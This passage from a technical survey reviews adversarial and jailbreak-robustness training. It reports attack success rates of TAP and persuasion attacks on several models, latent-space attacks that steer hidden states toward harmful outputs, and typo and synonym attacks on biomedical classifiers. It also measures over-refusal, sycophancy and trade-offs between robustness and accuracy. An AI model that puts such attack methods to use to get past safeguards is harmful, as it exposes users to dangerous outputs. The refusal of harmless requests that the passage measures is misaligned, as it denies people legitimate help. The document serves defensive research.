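Larger models tended to have lower attack success rates in this comparison, but the relationship was not statistically significant (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). With only seven models, even a fairly strong relationship can fail to reach significance, so this result is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The models also differ in their safety training, which could hide an effect of size or create the appearance of one. Howe and colleagues' comparisons within model families are better evidence on the effect of size.

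### When a newer version is less robust

Franco's study of three Anthropic models suggests that robustness can also fall from one version to the next. Anthropic did not run the study. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which also develops HackAgent, the attack tool he used. All three models faced 7,826 harmful requests under two attacks, TAP and PAP. Unlike TAP, PAP gets no feedback from the model:

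| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Average of the two | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| At least one (possible range) | 8.5–11.5% | 5.0–5.4% | 8.8–16.4% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, has the highest average. The last row gives ranges based on the counts in the study, because the combined rate must be at least the higher single rate and at most the sum of the two. The ranges for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 overlap, so the published figures don't show which of them is open to more requests. Fable 5 is more robust than both on all of these measures.

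Fable 5 led under TAP largely because it declined to answer more often. Among the prompts each model answered, TAP succeeded at fairly similar rates (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). The rates for persuasion differed much more, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

A test with fixed templates would have missed nearly all of this. Franco made about 47,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using encodings, role-play and similar templates. These succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time on Fable 5.

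The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has an important weakness. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model, because the original was no longer the strongest available. Better attacks could explain some of the apparent decline in robustness. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much.

The study also can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Franco had access only to the models' answers, and the three models may differ in their data, size and other safety training. Measuring that effect would require two copies of one model that differ only in adversarial training, with new attacks optimised against each. A team that already uses Fable 5 has the simpler task of repeating its own robustness tests before switching to Fable 5.1.

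## Measuring and limiting the loss on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training can make a model worse on ordinary inputs. For a classifier, the loss is a drop in accuracy on inputs that haven't been adversarially altered. A generative model may also write worse answers or refuse harmless requests, and standard knowledge benchmarks can miss both problems.

### Why the most accurate classifier may not be the most robust

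Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, however much data it trains on. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }0.95\\-y&\text{with probability }0.05\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\ldots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

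The reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number whose average, ηy, is shifted very slightly towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A classifier that uses only one of them is right 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

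An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts this average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is now almost always wrong. The same shift cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, which is 1 or −1:

| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Reliable feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the reliable feature is right with probability p, then:

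$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19δ. A model with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%.

A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs is wrong on only 1% of them, but the reliable feature is wrong on 5%. The classifier must therefore follow the weak features instead in at least four-fifths of those cases. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these cases, with the weak features contradicting the reliable one. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, but now they are wrong. Under attack, it is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

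Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on real handwritten digits. As they let a classifier use more of the weakly informative pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

### Setting the balance with TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs it gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to change the answer. If a classifier gets 2% of inputs wrong without an attack, and an attacker can change its correct answers on another 30%, its error under attack is 32%.

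Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)\;+\;\max_{X'}\,\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}$$

The classifier gives input X a score f(X), and the sign of the score is its answer. Y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and X′ is any version of the input that the threat model allows. The loss φ is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term is small when the answer is correct, and the second is small when the original and the altered input get the same answer. The second term does not use the correct label, whereas the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues compares the answer on the altered input with that label.

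The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. A small λ magnifies any disagreement between the two answers, so training favours robustness. When λ is very large, the classifier's behaviour barely changes the second term, so training favours accuracy.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between segments as wide as the attacker's largest shift. A classifier that labels every segment correctly makes no errors on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can always change its answer. One that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as λ grows and the second as λ shrinks to zero. A developer who gives robustness too much weight can therefore end up with a model that ignores its input.

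### How much of the loss is avoidable

Badly chosen perturbations cause the conflict in the stripes example. A shift that changes the classifier's answer also moves the input into a stripe with a different correct label, so the answer should change. The same problem arises when an automatic edit replaces "acute" with "severe" but keeps the old label. Developers can avoid this loss by choosing perturbations that preserve the correct label.

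Too little data is another possible cause, since robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few digit images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy because it taught the classifier which changes to ignore. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary ones, even when clean images were mixed into each batch. The benefit on small training sets may explain why Moradi and Samwald's biomedical classifiers improved slightly on ordinary text.

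Extra data could still help if a developer uses it differently. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of TRADES that adds inputs without human labels. An ordinary model labels these inputs, and the robust model trains to match those labels on both the original inputs and attacked versions. The robust model can therefore train on many more inputs than people could label.

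Several assumptions behind the theorem fail for language models trained to resist jailbreaks. The theorem assumes that a model is scored on the same inputs with and without an attack, but developers measure jailbreak resistance on harmful requests and usefulness on harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that refuses all the harmful requests and answers all the harmless ones. It also assumes unlimited data, while developers usually fine-tune a finished model on a small set of attacks. Hu and colleagues, for example, used 1,600 harmful prompts. Much of the loss in these models may therefore be avoidable.

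Weak features can still mislead these models. Words such as "poison" and "kill" are weak evidence that a request is harmful, so a model that relies on them will refuse many harmless requests. This can happen without an attacker because ordinary users also use these words.

Shifted embeddings may also contribute to over-refusal. Hu and colleagues limited only the number of attack steps, not the length of the shifts. A large shift could move a harmful request's embeddings close to those of a harmless one, and training would then teach the model to refuse both. Testing this explanation would require an experiment with several shift lengths.

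The theorem fits medical text classifiers better, since each sentence has one correct label and developers test the same sentences with and without edits.

### What different tests of usefulness detect

The comparison of training methods in *MIXAT* included several tests of ordinary performance. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. In MT-Bench, another language model grades open-ended answers. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and its score is the share that the model does not refuse. A smaller set of 40 simple, harmless questions copies the phrasing of HarmBench's harmful requests. These are the scores for Llama3-8B:

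| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | 40 simple questions | XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.8% | 73.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 58.0% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| LAT, released model | 58.3% | 67.3% | 100% | 63.6% |
| LAT, retrained | 55.9% | 72.2% | 97.5% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 60.2% | 58.6% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Simpler mixture | 59.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 59.1% | 55.6% | 85.0% | 40.0% |
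| MixAT with some GCG | 58.5% | 55.2% | 92.5% | 47.6% |

MixAT gave some of the best protection against jailbreaks, but it lowered the model's MT-Bench score by 17.7 points, and the model answered only 100 of the 250 XSTest requests, compared with 245 before training. A developer who checked only MMLU and two multiple-choice science tests would have missed these losses. The MMLU score fell by only 1.7 points and the science scores rose by about a point each, so the average of the three tests went up slightly, from 63.0% to 63.2%.

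Multiple-choice tests hide this loss because the model only has to pick one of the listed options, none of which is a refusal. The researchers also ran these tests without the markers that show a chat model where each message begins. Adding the markers lowered the MMLU score of Zephyr-7B without adversarial training only from 56.2% to 55.6%, but lowered the score of the version trained with R2D2 from 56.1% to 47.8%. Developers should therefore test a model in the format its users will use.

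The other columns also measure more than one kind of damage. Training on paraphrases alone preserved most of the XSTest score but reduced MT-Bench by almost 15 points, so the poorer answers were not just refusals. By contrast, the retrained LAT model conversed almost as well as before, but its score on the easier of the two science tests fell from 79.1% to 57.9%.

Larger models also refused too many harmless requests after MixAT training. The XSTest score fell from 99.2% to 40.4% for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and from 98.8% to 47.2% for one with 32 billion. Their MMLU scores fell by 2.1 and 0.4 points, respectively.

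#### How reliable the refusal scores are

Over-refusal varies widely between training runs. *MIXAT* reports three training runs of Zephyr-7B that differed only in random seed. Their XSTest scores were 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%, while their average multiple-choice scores stayed within 0.6 points of each other. The 7.6-point XSTest difference between the two MixAT versions of Llama3-8B is therefore too small to rank them.

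For each of the three Zephyr copies, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests. Choosing the copy with the highest XSTest compliance would therefore have gained 25.6 points over the lowest, with no measured loss of robustness. Training a copy cost about $11, so training several is an inexpensive precaution. The developer should then test the chosen copy on new requests, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

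Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Llama3-8B without adversarial training scored 98% on XSTest in *MIXAT* but 66% in the tests by Hu and colleagues. After training using MixAT with some GCG, its scores were close, at 47.6% and 45.6%. Training thus appears to lower the score by about 50 points in one study and 20 in the other. Differences in scoring or prompt format could explain why the studies disagree. Measuring the loss requires running the original and trained models through the same test.

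### Over-refusal in biology, chemistry and medicine

Many legitimate scientific questions contain the same words as requests from people who want to cause harm, so a model that refuses requests based on their vocabulary will also refuse people who need the information for their work. An emergency doctor may ask what dose of a common painkiller damages the liver, and a vaccine researcher may ask how a virus escapes antibodies. A chemist planning safe storage needs to know which substances react violently.

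XSTest covers everyday requests, so its scores do not show how often a model refuses questions in toxicology or microbiology. The refusal rate could be higher in those fields, because more of the vocabulary is alarming, or lower, because the wording is technical and professional. A hospital or laboratory has to measure the rate with its own questions.

Developers should report the refusal rate separately for each speciality, because an institution's average can be low even when the model often refuses some users. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's questions resemble dangerous ones, and that the model refuses 60% of these, as MixAT's version of Llama3-8B did on XSTest, and answers everything else. The hospital's overall refusal rate is only 3%, but the model would refuse nearly 60% of the questions from a toxicologist whose questions nearly all resemble dangerous ones.

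Refusals can also bias research without anyone noticing. Suppose an assistant screens papers for a review of treatments for pesticide poisoning, and the software treats every reply other than "include" as an exclusion. Each refusal then excludes a paper, and papers that describe the poisoning in detail are the most likely to be lost. The software should record refusals separately and send those papers to a person.

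To test for this fault, specialists need to write pairs of questions, each with a legitimate question that sounds dangerous and a similar one that the model should refuse. The developer then reports both the share of legitimate questions answered and the share of dangerous ones refused. Both figures are necessary. For example, RPO, the defence that adds a safety prompt, kept Llama3-8B's XSTest score at 97.6%, but at least one attack worked on every harmful request.

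### Ways to reduce the loss

#### Ordinary data in the mix

Most training methods include ordinary conversations so that the model keeps practising its normal work. This is often not enough. Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT and a set of ordinary conversations called UltraChat. They then had a judge model compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. A win rate of 50% means that the answers are equally good:

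| Model | Win rate before CAT | After CAT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% |

All six models got worse, and four went from better than the reference model to worse. Fu and Wang's penalty on the embedding matrix, described earlier, raised the win rate for Vicuna and Mistral but lowered it for the other four.

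One likely reason is that few ordinary conversations resemble harmful requests. The model learns from them how to write a recipe or an email, but it gets little practice distinguishing a doctor's question about poison from a would-be poisoner's.

#### A penalty for drifting from the original model

Training on recorded answers also pushes the model towards the style of whoever wrote them. A drift penalty avoids this by comparing the model with its own earlier version. Hu and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

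$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\sum_{y}P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here x is an ordinary prompt, y is a possible answer, θ₀ is the original model and θ is the model in training. Suppose the original model answers a question 90% of the time and refuses it 10%. If training changes these rates to 80% and 20%, the penalty is 0.04. If training changes them to 10% and 90%, the penalty is 1.76.

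The weight on this penalty works much like λ in TRADES, since a larger weight keeps more of the original behaviour but limits the defence more. Hu and colleagues varied this weight and the number of attack steps to produce DAT models with different balances of compliance and robustness. Some complied with XSTest requests almost as often as the original Llama3-8B, and these still resisted the inpainting attack as well as earlier methods did.

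Their main DAT model lost more performance. Its MMLU score stayed at about 64%, but its XSTest score fell from 66% to 46.4%. CAT trained with the same penalty also scored 46.4% on XSTest. The penalty evidently protected the model's knowledge much better than its judgement about borderline requests, probably because the penalty was calculated on ordinary conversations.

The trade-off was severe for both versions of LAT that *MIXAT* tested on Zephyr-7B. The version with a KL penalty kept the XSTest score at 93.2% but gave almost no protection against the combined attacks. The version that trained on ordinary answers instead was more robust, but its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

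#### Harmless neighbours of harmful prompts

Developers can reduce refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful by adding such requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from the experiment by Guo and colleagues described earlier, in which GPT-5-Mini refused more harmless requests when the researchers left such tasks out of training.

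Training on these prompts can make a benchmark score misleading. Hu and colleagues found that circuit breakers scored 67.2% on XSTest, the best result of any defence they tested on Llama3-8B, but noted that the method's training data included XSTest. For a scientific system, one group of specialists could write the training questions and another the test questions. The test would then show whether the model has learned to recognise legitimate science or just one group's way of asking about it.

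#### Scaling the trained adapter

Changing the weight in TRADES or on a drift penalty requires retraining, but a developer can adjust the strength of a low-rank adapter after training. In the *MIXAT* tests described earlier, Zephyr-7B refused too much only at adapter strengths above 1. As the strength rose, the attack success rate fell faster for MixAT than for CAT, and MixAT was about as useful as CAT or more useful at every strength.

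Zephyr-7B is a favourable case because it scored 74% on XSTest at full strength, compared with 40% for Llama3-8B. On a model that refuses more, a developer may have to reduce the strength further and lose more protection.

#### Target-free latent training

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a drift penalty and harmless neighbours with a new way of attacking hidden states. Earlier targeted methods push the model towards one prepared harmful answer, so training mostly covers one style of failure, such as plain compliance. The new method needs no prepared answer and searches for many different changes to the hidden states that each strongly alter the model's behaviour.

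The attack adds a direction v_k to the hidden states at an early layer. It then measures how far the hidden states move at a later layer, where the model's decision to refuse or comply takes shape, and averages this movement over a batch of harmful prompts. The average movements c₁ to c_K form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack looks for directions that maximise the matrix's nuclear norm:

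$$\max_{v_1,\ldots,v_K}\;\lVert C\rVert_*=\sum_i\sigma_i(C),\qquad \lVert v_k\rVert_2=1$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values σᵢ. It grows when the movements are larger and when they differ more from each other. Two directions that cause the same movement of length 1 give a norm of √2, about 1.41, while two movements of length 1 at right angles give a norm of 2. The attack therefore gains little from finding the same weakness twice. The directions it found produced different kinds of harmful answer, including role-play, computer code and replies in other languages.

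Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts when its hidden states are pushed in any of these directions. On harmless prompts, a KL penalty keeps the model's answers under the same pushes close to the original model's answers when it isn't pushed. This extends the idea behind TRADES by requiring the model to behave consistently on harmless inputs even when its hidden states change. The training data contained 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The last group came from OR-Bench, a collection of borderline requests.

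Chen and colleagues tested three models on separate OR-Bench prompts and on seven kinds of jailbreak. In this table, the first number is the share of harmless requests refused, and the second is the average harmfulness score over the seven jailbreaks. Lower is better for both:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5.6% / 29.4 | 10.0% / 15.7 | 1.2% / 50.8 |
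| Targeted LAT | 21.5% / 10.2 | 38.4% / 6.6 | 4.7% / 12.7 |
| DAT | 15.4% / 8.7 | 27.4% / 6.3 | 3.3% / 10.9 |
| Target-free | 12.5% / 4.1 | 19.5% / 4.2 | 4.2% / 5.3 |

Qwen and Llama refused fewer harmless requests with the new method than with the other defences, and also gave less harmful answers under attack. Mistral refused slightly fewer harmless requests with DAT. The new method lowered general test scores only slightly, and the average score on a set of academic questions fell by 2.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 points for the other two models. But Llama still refused almost twice as many harmless requests as it did before training.

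In a separate experiment on Qwen, Chen and colleagues varied only the attack directions. Training on the 64 most different directions gave about as much robustness as training on all 512, and both worked much better than training on a single targeted direction. This is good evidence that variety explains the gain in robustness. The result does not explain the lower refusal rate, which may come mainly from the 1,000 borderline prompts. Training a version without those prompts would show whether it does. The test prompts came from the same collection as the borderline training prompts, so the refusal rate could be higher on a toxicologist's questions.

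### A break-even calculation

Whether a loss on ordinary inputs is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Let q be the share of inputs that are manipulated, a the fall in attack success and c the fall in clean accuracy. Training pays if the attacks it prevents would have cost more than the ordinary errors it adds:

$$q\,a\,C_{\text{attack}}>(1-q)\,c\,C_{\text{error}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{C_{\text{attack}}}{C_{\text{error}}}>\frac{(1-q)\,c}{q\,a}$$

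Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is manipulated. On Llama3-8B, MixAT reduced the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack worked by 65 points, from 90% to 25%, and lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. At those rates, out of a million inputs, training would prevent 650 successful attacks among the 1,000 manipulated inputs and add 16,983 errors among the other 999,000. That is about 26 added errors for each attack prevented, so the training is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than about 26 ordinary errors.

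The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one of them:

| Assumption | A successful attack must cost more than |
|---|---:|
| As above | 26 ordinary errors |
| 1 input in 100 is manipulated | 2.6 |
| 1 input in 10,000 is manipulated | 262 |
| Attack success falls by only 4 points | 425 |
| 5% of ordinary requests sound dangerous | 71 |

Nasr and colleagues found the 4-point fall when they attacked Meta SecAlign with an adaptive search. A developer who used only results from fixed attacks could therefore underestimate the break-even cost by a large factor.

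The last row adds over-refusal, which MMLU does not measure. If 5% of ordinary requests sound dangerous and compliance with them falls by 58 points, as on XSTest, training adds 28,971 refusals per million inputs. The threshold of 71 counts each refusal as a full error, but a refusal may do less harm than a wrong answer because the user can see it and look elsewhere. If it does a tenth as much harm, the threshold falls to about 31.

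The share of manipulated inputs, q, is usually the hardest number to estimate. A hospital's private system may see almost no deliberate attacks, while an assistant that reads papers from the open web may see many. A developer who cannot estimate q can instead calculate how high it must be for adversarial training to be worthwhile. For instance, if a successful attack does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors, MixAT is worthwhile once about 1 input in 38,000 is manipulated, ignoring over-refusal.

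## Results on biomedical and other scientific text

Most of the models described so far are chat models and agents that do everyday tasks. Researchers have less often tested trained defences on medical and scientific material. The broadest study, by Moradi and Samwald, used an older kind of model called an encoder. An encoder turns text into numbers, from which a small final layer picks a label or a score, so it can't write answers, including forbidden ones.

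### Typos and synonyms in biomedical classifiers

Moradi and Samwald tested four encoders. BioBERT had learned from biomedical abstracts and papers, SciBERT from papers in several sciences, BioMed-RoBERTa from 2.7 million biomedical papers, and Bio-ClinicalBERT from two million clinical notes. They fine-tuned each one separately for five tasks:

- BioText: label how a disease and a treatment are related.
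- MedNLI: decide whether one medical sentence implies another.
- MedSTS: score how similar two clinical sentences are.
- PubMed-RCT: label each sentence of an abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion.
- PubMed-QA: answer research questions using abstracts.

They then attacked the encoders with four programs. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose which letters or words to swap. DeepWordBug uses only the model's outputs and misspells the words that most affect those outputs. TextBugger misspells or replaces important words, with or without using gradients. TextFooler replaces words with supposed synonyms.

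Misspellings lowered scores by 21 points on average, and word replacements by 18.9. Moradi and Samwald suggest that misspellings did more damage because an encoder splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, and the pieces of a misspelt word rarely appeared in its training data.

For the defence, they attacked the training data, mixed the altered texts with the originals and fine-tuned the encoders again from scratch. They made three versions of each encoder, trained on misspellings, word replacements or both. Scores on attacked text rose by 11.3 points on average and scores on ordinary text by 2.4, but these figures are averages over all three versions. Training on both kinds of edit worked best, with gains of 13.2 and 3.3 points. The table shows the results for this version, averaged over the four encoders:

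| Task | Training examples | Ordinary text, before | Attacked text, before | Attacked text, after | Ordinary text, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BioText | 2,919 | 90.8 | 71.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 |
| MedNLI | 11,232 | 86.2 | 67.7 | 79.6 | 89.7 |
| MedSTS | 675 | 87.3 | 68.4 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
| PubMed-RCT | 190,000 | 92.0 | 67.9 | 84.1 | 94.4 |
| PubMed-QA | 8,000 | 82.5 | 63.4 | 75.9 | 85.6 |

On PubMed-QA, for example, BioBERT answered 81.7% of the 1,000 ordinary test questions correctly. Its accuracy on attacked questions averaged 63.9%, ranging from 61.5% to 66.2% depending on the attack. After training on both kinds of edit, it answered 76.4% of the attacked questions and 85.1% of the ordinary ones correctly, so the gap between the two scores fell from 17.8 points to 8.7. If the attacks never turned a wrong answer into a right one, they made about 22% of BioBERT's correct answers wrong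 before this training and 10% afterwards.

#### Whether the attacks were new

Moradi and Samwald do not say that they ran new attacks against the trained encoders, which would be the most convincing test of these gains. They describe testing the trained encoders on the samples that the attack methods had generated, and they measure each gain from the original encoder's average score on those samples. This suggests that they reused attacks made against the original encoders.

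If so, the 76.4% shows only that the trained BioBERT can cope with edits chosen to fool its predecessor. The score could be much lower against someone who searched for new edits, just as Gemini 2.5 looked far more robust against old attacks than against new ones.

Some of the gain may not come from adversarial training, because an attack tailored to one copy of a model often fails on another. Suppose a second BioBERT, fine-tuned only on ordinary data, resisted half the edits that had fooled the first. It would score about 73% on the old attacks, and adversarial training would account for only 3.6 of the 12.5 points gained.

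The BioText results are consistent with this explanation. BioBERT trained only on misspellings scored 84.1% on the full set of attacks, which weighted misspellings and word replacements equally. Before this training, it had scored 71.8% on word replacements. If that score had not risen, BioBERT would have needed 96.4% on misspellings to average 84.1%, which is higher than the 92.2% it scored on ordinary text. Its score on word replacements must therefore have risen, although it had not trained on any. BioBERT may have learned something general about altered text, or attacks designed against the old copy may simply work less well on the new one. Testing a copy fine-tuned only on ordinary data would show which explanation is right.

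The attacks also seem to have been fairly weak. TextFooler reversed about a fifth of BioBERT's correct answers on PubMed-QA, while Morris and colleagues found that it succeeded over 80% of the time on other tasks before they tightened its checks. TextBugger's misspellings lowered scores by an average of 20.3 points when it could use the encoder's gradients and 21.8 points when it couldn't. An attacker can ignore the gradients, so a thorough search should do at least as well with them as without.

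#### Why scores on ordinary text rose

Moradi and Samwald explain the higher scores on ordinary text as *regularisation*, which means discouraging a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. For small changes of size ε, the loss that adversarial training minimises is approximately:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL(x)\rVert$$

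The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is large when a slight change to the input would change the loss sharply, so training pushes the model to rely less on the exact details of the input. In the earlier linear classifier, the worst shift lowered the score by ε times the length of the weight vector. Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, as many regularisation methods do.

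The formula is only a rough guide for text, because changing a word is not a small shift, but the reasoning is similar. A model might learn from a few training sentences that the word "capsule" signals a treatment. If some training examples misspell "capsule", the model has to use the rest of the sentence too, which helps it with ordinary sentences that describe a treatment in other words.

Regularisation should help most when there is little training data. The largest gain on ordinary text was 3.9 points on MedSTS, with only 675 training pairs, and the smallest was 2.3 points on PubMed-RCT, with 190,000 training examples. Moradi and Samwald think the difficulty of the tasks explains this pattern, but the amount of training data explains it about as well, and Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern with images. Scores on ordinary text rose in all 60 combinations of encoder, task and training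 set, so the overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Individual gains are less certain, since the 3.6-point gain on BioText amounts to only about 13 of 368 test sentences.

Training on word replacements raised scores more on ordinary text (2.7 points, compared with 1.3 for misspellings), while training on misspellings raised them more on attacked text (11.5 points, compared with 9.2 for word replacements). Word replacements probably helped more on ordinary text because ordinary abstracts contain many synonyms but few typos. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared training methods and found a similar split, with altered input text giving better robustness and perturbed embeddings giving better performance on ordinary text. A higher score on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that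 a model has become more robust to attacks.

### Swapped topics in study-design classification

Ming and colleagues studied a classifier that assigns up to 61 labels, such as "case-control study", to a biomedical article. It often lost correct labels when they replaced topic words, such as the names of diseases and drugs, and then added random edits. They tried two ways to reduce its dependence on topic words.

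The first was *entity masking*. In half of the training articles, a program replaced the names of diseases, drugs, body parts and similar concepts with markers that gave only the type of concept. Without those names, the classifier had to rely more on words that describe the method, such as "randomised".

The second was *domain-adversarial training*, which has a confusingly similar name but involves no attacker and no manipulated inputs. The contest is between two parts of one network. An encoder turns the article into a list of numbers, and two classifiers read that list. One predicts the study design, while the other predicts which of 53 broad topics, such as cardiovascular disease, the article covers. Training improves both classifiers in the usual way, but reverses the topic classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder:

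$$\theta_{\text{enc}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{enc}}-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{design}}}{\partial\theta_{\text{enc}}}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{topic}}}{\partial\theta_{\text{enc}}}\right)$$

Here θ_enc is the encoder's weights, η is the learning rate, and the two losses measure the errors in predicting design and topic. An ordinary update would subtract both gradients. The second minus sign moves the encoder's weights in the direction that makes the topic harder to predict, so the list of numbers gradually loses information about the topic. The constant λ starts at zero and rises to 0.5 during training, so that the topic classifier is partly trained before the encoder starts removing this information.

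The table gives F1 scores on ordinary articles and on articles with every identified topic word replaced and random edits added. The last column is the share of correct labels that the classifier lost after these changes:

| Training | F1, ordinary articles | F1, altered articles | Correct labels lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Entity masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
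| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking provided nearly all the gain in robustness. Domain-adversarial training alone raised the score on altered articles by only 0.003 and increased training time from about 11 hours to 20. It may have helped so little because it removes information about 53 broad topics, while the test replaces individual drugs and diseases.

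The test also favours masking because Ming and colleagues used the same program, MetaMap, to find the words to mask in training and the words to replace in testing, and both steps covered the same six groups of concepts. Articles about diseases absent from the training data would be a fairer test of whether the classifier now relies on a study's methods.

Training did not lower the F1 score on ordinary articles, but it changed the balance of errors. With both methods, recall rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, so the classifier missed fewer correct labels, while precision fell from 67.7% to 65.2%, so a larger share of the labels it assigned were wrong. This suits a team screening papers, for whom missing a relevant paper is worse than including an irrelevant one.

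Ming and colleagues report that the small gains in F1 on ordinary articles are statistically significant. However, they ran a t-test on 1,000 random resamples of one test set, and with enough resamples such a test can make almost any difference look significant. The safer conclusion is that robustness improved without a measurable loss in F1.

The benefit varied between labels. For randomised controlled trials in humans, altering the articles lowered the original classifier's F1 by 0.192 and the masked version's by 0.101. For case reports, the drop was large whichever training method the researchers used. Ming and colleagues note that a phrase such as "a 45-year-old man" is part of an article's topic but also good evidence that the article describes a single patient.

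Removing such clues can cause new errors. The original classifier correctly labelled an article on a randomised trial in pigs as a veterinary trial, with a probability of 0.559. After training with both methods, the probability fell to 0.495 and the classifier missed the label. Masking every training article instead of half lowered F1 to 0.661 on ordinary articles and 0.591 on altered ones. Developers therefore need to decide which topic words are irrelevant to each label, just as they decide which edits preserve the label.

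### Training chat models to reject false medical premises

The closest equivalent for generative models is training them to reject requests that rest on a false premise. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to write a letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The brand and generic names referred to the same drug, so the advice made no sense. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

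GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but in fewer than half of the cases. This behaviour, in which a model goes along with a user's false belief although it has the knowledge to correct it, is called *sycophancy*.

Instructions alone solved much of the problem for the larger models. When told that they could refuse and asked to recall the relation between the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. GPT-4o-mini refused in 62%. Llama3-8B also refused more often, but usually without explaining what was wrong.

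Chen and colleagues then trained the two smaller models to refuse without these instructions. They built 100 requests from 50 pairs of drug names, using each pair in both directions, and collected one good answer to each from each of three GPT models that had received the instructions. They then paired these answers with the requests alone, without the instructions, to make 300 training examples. Training Llama3-8B took under an hour and cost less than $10.

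They tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data:

| Model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Gave the right reason, before | Gave the right reason, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 5% | 79% |
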